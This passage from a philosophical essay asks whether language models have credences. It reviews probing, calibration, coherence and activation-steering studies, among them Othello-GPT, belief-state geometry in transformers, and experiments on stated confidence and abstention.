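For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The input for each game was a list of squares in order of play, without the board, colours or rules. In new games, the move the network gave the highest probability was legal 99.99% of the time.

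A game can open with any of four moves. To check whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues retrained it on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but when they tested the network on games with every opening, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. A table of the move sequences in the training games would have no row for any game that begins with C5. Li and colleagues note that some of the same boards may have come up in training, since different moves can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves, so it could use a table with one row per board only after working out the board from the moves.

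To see whether the network does this, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% it got wrong on an untrained network. A probe with one more layer got the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

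A more powerful probe may do some of the computation itself, however. Yetman warns that a probe more complex than the network could extract information the network has no means of using. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg largely answered this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by finding that a linear probe works well if it looks for "my colour" and "opponent's colour" instead of black and white.

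Even a simple probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it.

Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different state. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions before the change. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. No table of legal games has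 an entry for such a board. The later layers undid part of each change, so Li and colleagues had to repeat the adjustment layer by layer.

According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), careful studies of Othello-GPT show that it has an internal model of the board but also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics". One such heuristic might be that if the player has just taken C4, D4 held an opponent's disc and E4 held one of the player's own, then D4 changes colour. A network might learn hundreds of these special cases, which together cover nearly every situation, where a person would learn one rule for trapping discs and apply it in every direction.

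Local rules are compatible with the common-cause condition if the network uses them to work out the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that the network first updates its board and then predicts legal moves from it. If that is right, a single board state is behind many predictions, even if many separate rules produce it. The rules would be a problem if they led straight from the list of moves to the predictions, but the small errors after Li and colleagues' changes suggest that they mostly don't.

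In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and, without labelled examples, matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the internal representation of the board was a quirk of one network, but it doesn't answer the point about heuristics, which concerns how a network computes that representation.

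The Othello-GPT example still leaves out uncertainty, which is essential to credence. The moves determine the board, so an observer who keeps track of them has no reason to be unsure about it.

### What an ideal observer would expect

A hidden Markov process is always in one of several states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a next state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees only the symbols.

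*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the simple example of a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. Its three hidden states are its three places in the cycle. An observer who knows how the source works but starts watching at an unknown moment assigns each state a probability of 1/3.

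The observer sees a 1. A source about to emit 0 could not have produced it, a source about to emit 1 was certain to produce it, and a source about to emit a random bit had a 50% chance of producing it. So the source was twice as likely to be about to emit 1 as a random bit. It has since moved on one place, so it is now about to emit a random bit with probability 2/3 and about to emit 0 with probability 1/3. At every step the observer multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that that state would emit the symbol just seen, moves the results along to the next states and divides by their total. This is Bayes' rule, which the rain forecaster used, adjusted for the source's movement.

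| Symbols seen | About to emit 0 | About to emit 1 | About to emit a random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Theorists of prediction call the three probabilities in the middle columns the observer's belief state. Using this technical term for a network doesn't settle whether the network believes anything. In three of the four rows the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the belief states differ, and so do the forecasts for the symbol after that. An observer who kept only the probability of 1/2 would lose information it needs for that later forecast.

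### Belief states in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained small networks on sources of this kind to see whether the belief states would appear in their activations. One source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. It usually stays in the same state between steps, and each state emits a different letter about 77% of the time. An observer's belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

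The network saw at most ten letters at a time, so an exhaustive table of its forecasts would have 88,572 rows. It trained on at least 64 million sequences, but only 59,049 different ten-letter sequences exist. Good forecasts would therefore be weak evidence that it had learned anything more general than a table.

After training, Shai and colleagues found the weighted sums of the network's 64 final activations that came closest to the ideal observer's three probabilities. When they plotted these sums, the fractal appeared. It still appeared when they fitted the weights on 20% of the cases and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that each was paired with the wrong sequence, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it wasn't built into the network's design.

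Shai and colleagues' other test used a source that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. An observer of this source can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Training rewards a network only for that forecast, so the network could have merged these states. The researchers measured the distance between each pair of belief states in the activations, then compared these distances with those between the ideal observer's beliefs and those between its next-symbol forecasts. The activation distances matched the belief distances with a score of 0.95 and the forecast distances with a score of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect fit. The network therefore kept many states apart even though they predict the same next symbol. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the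 layers.

Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built network that predicts the same source perfectly without laying out the belief states in this simple way, so the result was not inevitable. But they didn't change the activations of their trained network to see whether its forecasts would change accordingly, and they say they didn't test whether it uses the belief states for Bayesian updating.

### How a network updates

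An ideal observer computes each belief state from the previous one, while a transformer, the type of network used in all these experiments, processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 gets around this difficulty.

The network's attention step, which collects information from earlier positions, calculates the change in belief that each letter alone would justify, shrinks it according to how long ago the letter appeared, and adds up the results. In one version of the source, each further step back shrinks the change to 55% of its size, because the source may have changed state since then. The total is not quite what Bayes' rule gives, because it ignores how each letter affects the significance of the others, and the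 next part of the network corrects it.

Piotrowski and colleagues calculated the shrinking factor from the source's probabilities and then found the same pattern in the trained network. Their theory also predicted that a network with only one attention head, the unit that does the collecting, would do badly if the source changed state often enough. The factor then becomes negative, so a letter's effect should switch between positive and negative with each step back, but attention weights can't be negative. The one-head network did do badly, and a network with two heads succeeded by using one for the positive effects and the other for the negative ones. This would be hard to explain if the network were retrieving 88,572 separate forecasts. The theory fits less closely when the letters reveal the hidden state more clearly, and it doesn't fully describe the correcting step.

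### Belief states in language models

These networks had each learned from a single artificial source. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. Without explanation, they gave each model 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they had designed. The models' predictions stopped improving after about 5,000 to 10,000 letters. Linear probes could then recover the ideal observer's belief state with a fit between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

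Balcells and colleagues also ran an experiment missing from the earlier work, in which they replaced the activations at the last ten positions with those that would correspond to a different history of letters. The model's forecast then fitted the substitute history better than the real one. Inserting a random belief state instead did not move the forecast toward the substitute history.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. The models' forecasts were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks back three to five letters, so the models may not use everything that the probes find. The probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on no more than the previous one, which suggests that part of the fit comes from something other than belief states. Also, a simple formula gives the next-letter forecast from the belief state,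 so the change in activations might have worked through the forecast alone. Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the rest of the belief state affects predictions further ahead.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to several agents that exchange information. Each agent's belief state is a component of the whole system's belief state.

### A credence or only a statistic

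The rain machine's two rows marked 0.75 had only that number in common. In Shai and colleagues' networks, sequences that should leave an observer with the same opinion produce similar activations, and sequences that should leave it with slightly different opinions produce slightly different activations. The activations also contain more information than the answer. In the worked example, a lookup table would have the same entry, 1/2, in three rows, while a network with belief states has a different state for each.

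The belief state is a statistic of the input, meaning a quantity calculated from data, because the symbols seen so far determine it. Shai and colleagues describe belief states as minimal sufficient statistics, which keep everything in the past symbols that helps predict the future and nothing else. A sceptic can object that the belief state is therefore not a credence. But the signs the forecaster has observed likewise determine how confident she is of rain, and her confidence is still a credence. To deny that the network has a credence, the sceptic has to name something that the forecaster has and the network lacks.

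If we say the network is 2/3 confident that the source is about to emit a random bit, that credence might lack a definite subject, because infinitely many hidden processes produce exactly the same stream of symbols. The repeating source could have six hidden states instead of three, for example, and go through its cycle twice before returning to the start. The training data could not favour one version over the other. Shai and colleagues therefore locate the belief states in a space of probabilities over all future sequences of symbols. On that reading, the network's states are about the symbols to come, which can be the subject of a credence. A language model's 15% for "Sydney" could be right about what people write without being an opinion about Australia, but in this case there is nothing beyond the symbols to have an opinion about.

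A more serious objection is that the belief states in these small networks have only one known use. Evans thought that a belief can serve many different projects. The networks only forecast the next symbol, and nothing in them corresponds to wanting one symbol rather than another. The rain program, by contrast, used its stored probability both to buy tickets and to decide about the umbrella. Someone who agrees with Evans therefore lacks a good reason to call the networks' states credences. A mentalist who requires only a graded state that responds to evidence and causes forecasts has a fairly good reason to do so, though the evidence that these states cause the forecasts comes from the larger models.

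## The confidence a language model states and computes

The belief states in the small networks concern only upcoming symbols. A full-size language model also gives probabilities for claims about capital cities, films and medicines, and people can get these numbers from it in several ways. If a single internal state of confidence produces them all, different ways of asking about the same claim should give similar numbers, and whatever changes one number should change the others. If the model has instead learned many separate habits of wording, each habit may give good numbers in its own setting without any connection to the rest, like the rows of the rain table.

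### Three measurements and their distortions

Keeling and Street examine the three usual methods of inferring a model's credence: asking it for a percentage, counting its answers over many runs, and reading the probability it gives to a token such as "Yes". They doubt that any of these reliably reveals a credence, even if the model has one.

A model draws its "75%" at random from the possible next tokens, so a single report could differ from its credence by chance. People's reports vary too, and in both cases one can ask repeatedly and see where the answers cluster. Keeling and Street raise the deeper worry that training on human text teaches a model to write about confidence as people do, so it might write "I'm fairly sure" whether or not it is sure of anything.

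How often a model gives each answer depends on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature, the divisor that engineers adjust in temperature scaling. An 80 to 20 split between two answers at a temperature of 1 becomes 94 to 6 at 0.5 and 67 to 33 at 2, though the network is unchanged. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all tokens. But they find no account of why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. A person who is 70% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia doesn't say "Sydney" three times out of ten.

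Output probabilities are hard to treat as credences because they apply to tokens rather than propositions. Suppose a model is asked "Did David Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and assigns 60% to "Yes", 6% to "Sure", 20% to "No", 12% to "Probably" and 2% to everything else. Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning these probabilities into a credence.

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
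| Take "Yes" alone | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Add up the words that mean yes | 0.60 + 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Divide that by the total for yes and no words | 0.66 ÷ 0.86 | 0.77 |

A rule that takes the probability of "Yes" alone as the model's credence ignores "Sure". Adding the probabilities of all the yes words includes it, but the credences in the claim and its denial then total only 0.86. Dividing by that total makes them sum to 1 but discards "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine the 12% probability of that word with the probability that the word itself suggests.

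An experimenter can avoid much of this by offering two lettered options, as Kadavath and colleagues did with True and False. Even then, "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" may get a different probability from the shorter question. This difference doesn't prove that the model has no credence, since the method may just measure it badly. Keeling and Street therefore treat the existence of credences as a separate question, and say it is plausible but unsettled that language models have them.

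### Imitating a calibrated writer

Imitation can explain calibration without any credences in the model. Suppose weather presenters write "a 70% chance of rain" after describing falling pressure and dark cloud, and that it rains on 70% of those days. A model that learns to predict their text will write "70%" after similar descriptions. Its numbers are then calibrated because the presenters' numbers are, and they express the presenters' confidence rather than the model's. Like BERT's shortcut, this imitation works on new descriptions, so the argument from size doesn't count against it.

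The idea that a language model only imitates people's confidence can be tested. What people are unsure of depends on what they know, so a model that only imitates them should sound unsure about questions people find hard, including those it would get right, and sure about questions people find easy, including those it would get wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They call this P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they drew 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. Since a model might learn only how hard questions are in general, they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. The models were slightly better at predicting their own success than each other's, which general difficulty can't explain. However, because the models were trained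 to make these predictions, the result leaves open whether the percentages stated by a model without this training draw on the same information.

The skill also carried over unevenly to other tasks. A common score for it is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher P(IK) than one it can't, so guessing scores 0.5. After training on trivia alone, the largest model scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on predicting the last words of story passages, and its probabilities on new tasks were often badly calibrated.

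### Calibration over meanings

Kadavath and colleagues' early results on multiple-choice questions also depended heavily on how the questions were posed. They tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, and calibration improved with size and with worked examples in the prompt. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. They expected calibration to fail if the model couldn't see the options, because it could spread its probability over "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and many other ways of phrasing the same answer.

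Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether language models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. For each question they drew 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, so if 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The models came from four families and ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the questions covered trivia, hard facts, school mathematics and competition mathematics. Across more than 650 evaluations, base models, which have learned only to predict the next token, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters.

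Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on what training rewards. Suppose a model gives its most probable answer a probability of 70% in cases where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer until they total 60% would save about 0.03 bits per question in encoding the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. They then assume that training makes the easy improvements, which is plausible, but they don't fully prove it.

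Whether the adjustment is easy depends on what the model can work out before it starts to write. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" begin with different tokens, so to make all three less likely, the model has to take into account, before it writes anything, how likely it is to answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration only where a base model can easily learn to forecast the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. They tested this on school mathematics by attaching a small module to models of five sizes and training it to forecast each model's answers. The models whose modules forecast best were also the best calibrated.

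The same condition predicts where calibration should fail. A model that works through a hard problem step by step can't predict its answer in advance, and base models that reasoned this way about mathematics were badly calibrated. On the school problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers. Training that rewards preferred answers instead of accurate text prediction also removes the reason to expect calibration. In one family built on a 7-billion-parameter model, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences between answers made its calibration much worse. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that training on human ratings worsened calibration, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely restored it on three tests. Like the bank's histogram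 binning, adjusting the temperature adds no knowledge about any particular question.

If the explanation is right, base models have something that applies across many wordings of one answer, which separate habits of wording would not provide. But it reflects the model's own tendency to give that answer. That tendency is calibrated because the training text contains right answers about as often as calibration requires, so Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not predict calibration on questions about common misconceptions, where the text is often wrong. This is again close to imitation, though of a whole population of writers rather than one careful forecaster. However, Kadavath and colleagues' large models were well calibrated on a collection of such questions when they could see the options, which is some evidence against this account.

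### Whether the numbers fit together

A calibrated system's answers can contradict one another. Suppose the 10,000 claims in the earlier benchmark table are 5,000 claims and their denials, and someone fills in the table as before, ignoring which claim goes with which denial. The table's calibration error is still 0, but it may give 85% to a claim and 55% to its denial. The sum of a pair's two confidences will differ from 100% by an average of about 26 percentage points.

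Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this kind of test on Jev, a commercial model that answers yes/no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text, and on the open language model Qwen3.8-27B. They measured Qwen's confidence both from token probabilities and by asking it for percentages. They used 160 items, such as a pair of sentences where the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so they could ask whether the label was X, whether it was not X, whether it was one of the other two, and which label applied. This gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation.

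| | Average distance from a total of 100% | Average total | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 6.4 points | 105% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 29.3 points | 74% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, stated percentages | 12.2 points | 105% | 47 | 10 |

Qwen's token probabilities miss by about as much as the carelessly filled table, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. The table errs equally in both directions, while Qwen's token probabilities lean heavily towards "no". Qwen gave an average of 11% to the statement that the second sentence follows from the first and only 42% to the statement that it doesn't. Yet when Li and colleagues asked Qwen for percentages, it leaned slightly towards "yes". They conclude that some of the incoherence comes from the method used to read out a probability, not from the model's underlying judgment.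 If so, a single credence could still underlie both sets of numbers, but at least one of the two methods distorts it.

Incoherence is poor evidence that a system lacks credences, because people are incoherent too. When people separately judge three or more possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%. Jev's added up to 114% on average. Other language models do better on the simplest check. Li and colleagues cite a study in which the probabilities GPT-5 gave to a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 100%.

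Li and colleagues did not test rewording in general, but they described the same possibility in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Jev's answers to the two descriptions differed by 6.0 points on average, and Qwen's token probabilities differed by 10.6. Jev's difference is about as large as its errors on negation, so some of those errors may come from sensitivity to wording rather than a failure to connect a statement with its denial.

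A model's response to an instruction about confidence can also depend on the wording. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told models to decline a question whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had no significant effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, so they tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. The paraphrases all asked for the same thing, so the difference lay in how Gemma used its confidence or whether it followed the instruction at all.

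### New and conflicting evidence

A person's confidence should also respond to what she learns. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave models questions with different kinds of passage and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions.

| Passage | Average stated confidence | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
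| Supports the right answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| About half of the supporting passage | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Supporting passage plus sentences that contradict it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Contradicts the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% |

Kim and colleagues found that good evidence raised language models' confidence, and that half of that evidence raised it less. Passages from reputable sources produced higher stated confidence than anonymous posts. But an irrelevant passage, which should change nothing, lowered confidence by more than six points. They conclude that the models follow the rules of Bayesian reasoning only when the evidence is good.

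The conflicting passages are harder to interpret because the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and a misleading passage could change the answer. If a passage leads a model to answer that animal cells get their energy from chloroplasts, a confidence of 80% in "chloroplasts" may be a sensible response to bad information. This may also explain why, when Kim and colleagues supplied faulty reasoning on mathematics problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3% while its confidence rose from 74% to 93%. A cleaner test would track the probability a model gives one fixed claim as the evidence changes.

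Kadavath and colleagues came closer to that, since P(IK) is always the probability that the model will answer correctly. It rose when they added a document relevant to a trivia question. On mathematics problems, it responded appropriately to both good and misleading hints.

### What a larger table could pass

A table could still pass all of these tests if someone filled it in more carefully. Li and colleagues ask ten questions about each of 160 items, so the table would need 1,600 rows. For each item, someone could choose three probabilities that add up to 100% and work out all ten answers from them. Li and colleagues point out that a system that always gives one third to a single label and two thirds to its complement passes every check but conveys nothing about the item. Testing seven kinds of passage makes the table seven times larger. The rain table already passes both kinds of test,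 because the forecaster used Bayes' rule to work out its rows.

The tests count against a table of unrelated entries, but not against one that someone computed from a consistent set of probabilities. Open-ended testing would make even that table impossibly large, but a calculator could pass tests on its own subject, and a good imitator might pass too. Whether a single state underlies the answers depends on what happens inside the system.

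### Changing confidence from the inside

Probes can often use a model's activations as it reads a statement to predict, better than chance, whether the statement is true. Keeling and Street give two reasons why such a probe may not have found a credence. The model might have desires that correlate with the truth, and a probe would detect those as well. Also, a state that distinguishes true statements from false ones need not come in degrees, as a credence does. Herrmann and Levinstein have proposed criteria for calling such a state a belief.

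Interventions on stated confidence provide stronger evidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own answers, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so at the line break it has no information that a request is coming. If it worked out its confidence only on request, changes at the line break shouldn't affect the rating.

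The researchers computed the average difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added it to the activations on 200 other questions, a method called steering. Adding the difference at the line break raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Steering had no effect at the next token or just before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first word.

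They also replaced the line-break activations of a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings caused some general disruption but no comparable shift. In Gemma, something that accompanies low confidence about one question also produces low confidence about another, and the rain table has nothing like this.

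The result held for percentages instead of verbal ratings, for mathematics and exam questions, and mostly for two other models, one of which reasons at length before answering. But intervening at any single point was only partly effective. When Kumaran and colleagues cut the connections that carry information from the answer to the line break, about 20% of the ratings changed. They think this is the main route but not the only one.

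A model's confidence may affect what it does as well as the rating it writes. In the abstention experiments, Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. The more confident it had been the first time, the less often it declined, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. Confidence predicted its choices about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or type did.

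They then steered Gemma on 500 questions that they hadn't used to find the direction. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

The effect is large, but its cause is less certain. The researchers had found the direction by comparing questions where Gemma strongly preferred its best answer over declining with questions where that preference was slight. The direction may therefore partly represent a tendency to answer rather than decline. They estimate that 67.1% of the effect came from probability shifting from declining to the answers, and take this as evidence that confidence drives the choice. But that measure includes the probability of declining, so a direct push towards answering would have produced much the same figure.

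### One state or several

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities differ in its internal computation as well as in its output. In the trivia experiments, six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10.0% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38.0%. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the rating comes from a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. A model that relied only on its token probabilities could hardly detect an error in an answer to which it had just assigned high probability.

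The extra information doesn't make the ratings more accurate. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than Gemma's ratings did, scoring 0.75 against 0.71, where guessing would score 0.5. Stated confidence also predicted correctness less well than token probabilities in the abstention experiments. But in all four models, it helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. They propose that both numbers partly reflect one richer internal state. Two separate states that each influence the decision would produce the same pattern, so the prediction alone can't show which explanation is correct.

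Some of what steering changes may be only the way a model talks. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, gave three models the same questions under 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence, and used the differences to find a direction for steering. Because the question stays the same while the prompt changes, this direction could control how sure the model sounds without changing its estimate of whether it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) separates the directions for stated confidence and for token probabilities and tests how each affects whether a model declines to answer. It concludes that reported confidence has more to do with how committed a model is to its answer than with whether the answer is right.

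Even a direction that steers a model's confidence on every question is not yet a credence in any one claim. Steering the model towards high confidence on hundreds of questions at once resembles turning the dial on the rain table, which changed every forecast without connecting the rows. The swaps between questions come closer to showing a credence, because they change the model's confidence in a single answer, but the researchers tracked the effect of that change only on the model's next rating.

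An experimenter could test the common-cause condition on a single claim by lowering a model's confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The experimenter would then check whether the percentage the model gives the claim, the percentage it gives the denial, and its choice to answer all change together, while its answers about Ottawa stay the same. Experiments so far show that a state of confidence can shift a rating and that steering can shift the choice to answer, but not that one state does both for the same claim.

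## Which conditions on internal structure sort the cases

Suppose an experimenter lowers a model's confidence about Canberra, and all its answers about Canberra change together. This shows that the model has a credence only if one state behind many answers is enough for a credence. Block's verdict on his conversation machine supports only a weak requirement, that the system not be an exhaustive table. One could also require that the system store much less than such a table would, or that evidence change the state itself. Philosophers with language models in mind have proposed two longer lists of requirements.

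### Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief

An experimenter can measure a person's confidence by offering her bets, but a language model can't receive money and may not want it. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside the network. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore looks for beliefs inside the model, and gives four criteria for deciding whether an internal state found by a probe counts as a belief.

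Accuracy requires the probe's readings of the state to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. If the model has credences, they should do well on a measure such as the Brier score. Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to help explain the model's success, and a state that is usually wrong couldn't do that. Lewis's principle of charity requires only beliefs that are reasonable given the evidence, which Herrmann and Levinstein find attractive in theory but much harder to test.

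Coherence requires that the credences roughly obey the laws of probability and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. They must also extend to combinations of sentences, so a method that finds the model's credence in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also find its credence in the sentence that joins them with "and".

Uniformity requires a system to use the same kind of state, read in the same way, for every subject. If one direction in the activations marked truth for sentences about cities and another marked it for sentences about plants, a probe trained on cities would not work on plants.

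The use condition requires that the model tend to rely on the state, as one relies on a belief, when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and asking whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it uses the state.

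All four conditions come in degrees, and no single one is enough. In earlier work, the same two philosophers tested probes that had distinguished true from false statements of common facts more than 80% of the time. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but isn't truth. Coherence by itself is weak evidence, because many properties other than truth satisfy it, such as being a sentence most Westerners believe.

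### Yetman's conditions for representation

Yetman's conditions are about representation, which is more basic than belief. They are meant to be jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature of the world or just of the system's input. He doesn't say that any of them is necessary.

The information condition is that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature. Information theory measures the reduction in bits:

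information = H(feature) − H(feature given the state)

Here H is the average surprise. In the rain example, it rains on 30% of days, so H for rain is 0.88 bits. On mornings when the forecaster checks all three signs, knowing which row the rain machine has selected reduces the average surprise to 0.60 bits. The row therefore carries about 0.28 bits of information about rain, while a card that reads "30%" every morning carries none.

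A state is exploitable if the system can make its behaviour depend on the state in a way that suits what the state is about. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto. He can exploit its information if he can use it to find his way, but not if he can only use it to soak up spilled milk.

The behaviour condition is that exploiting the information makes robust behaviour possible, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances don't upset. Robust behaviour need not succeed. Someone who always holds her map the wrong way round still has a map, even though she will reliably get lost.

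The role condition requires the state to be part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. For example, a driver's map carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the printer's stock, because nothing the driver does depends on that information.

Yetman treats Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria as conditions on belief, one kind of representation, and thinks his own conditions on behaviour and role would make their criterion of use more precise.

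### Running the conditions over the cases

In the table below, the conversation machine is Block's. The rain table is the version whose rows contain only decisions about tickets and umbrellas. It represents both hand-filled and compiled tables, because none of these conditions depends on who made the entries. The notebook is the procedure that stays calibrated by keeping a record of its past errors, and the calculator stores the result of Bayes' rule as *p*. The rain table, the notebook and the calculator all operate the same robot arm. The rain table and the calculator also correspond to Evans's two speakers.

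| Condition | Conversation machine | Rain table | Notebook | Calculator | Small networks | Language model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an exhaustive table | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Economy of storage | no | no | yes | yes | disputed | yes | yes |
| One state behind many answers | no | disputed | yes | yes | probably | partly | probably |
| Evidence changes the state | disputed | disputed | yes | yes | yes | disputed | yes |
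| Accuracy | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coherence | no | partly | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |
| Uniformity | no | trivially | trivially | trivially | trivially | doubtful | unknown |
| Use | no | disputed | yes | yes | probably | partly | yes |
| Information | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Exploitability | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Behaviour | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
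| Role | yes | yes | no | yes | probably | yes | yes |

The small networks that add numbers on a dial are a counterexample to the economy-of-storage condition. Each network follows a rule, but the connections to and from its 512 middle units have more than 100,000 adjustable values, while a table of all the sums has 12,769 entries. The condition would be more plausible if it concerned how storage grows with the number of possible questions, since a rule for addition needs little more room for larger numbers.

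The rain table's selected row determines every decision that morning, but it records only which signs are present. To make the machine less confident given the same signs, an engineer would have to rewrite up to a hundred entries one at a time. The forecaster can simply become less confident, for example if a neighbour persuades her that dark cloud matters less than she thought.

The same row satisfies all of Yetman's conditions. It carries information about rain, and the robot arm's behaviour depends on it in a suitable way and for every combination of signs. This is awkward for Yetman, who presents table look-up as an alternative to representation. The rain table has no unfamiliar inputs, and he holds that robustness depends on the task, so it wouldn't help him to reply that a table's behaviour isn't robust because it fails on unfamiliar inputs. It seems better to accept that a lookup table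 can represent things and to conclude that a credence requires more than a representation. The conversation machine likewise represents what the judge has typed, although it has no state that represents the wedding it talks about.

### Evidence and the state it changes

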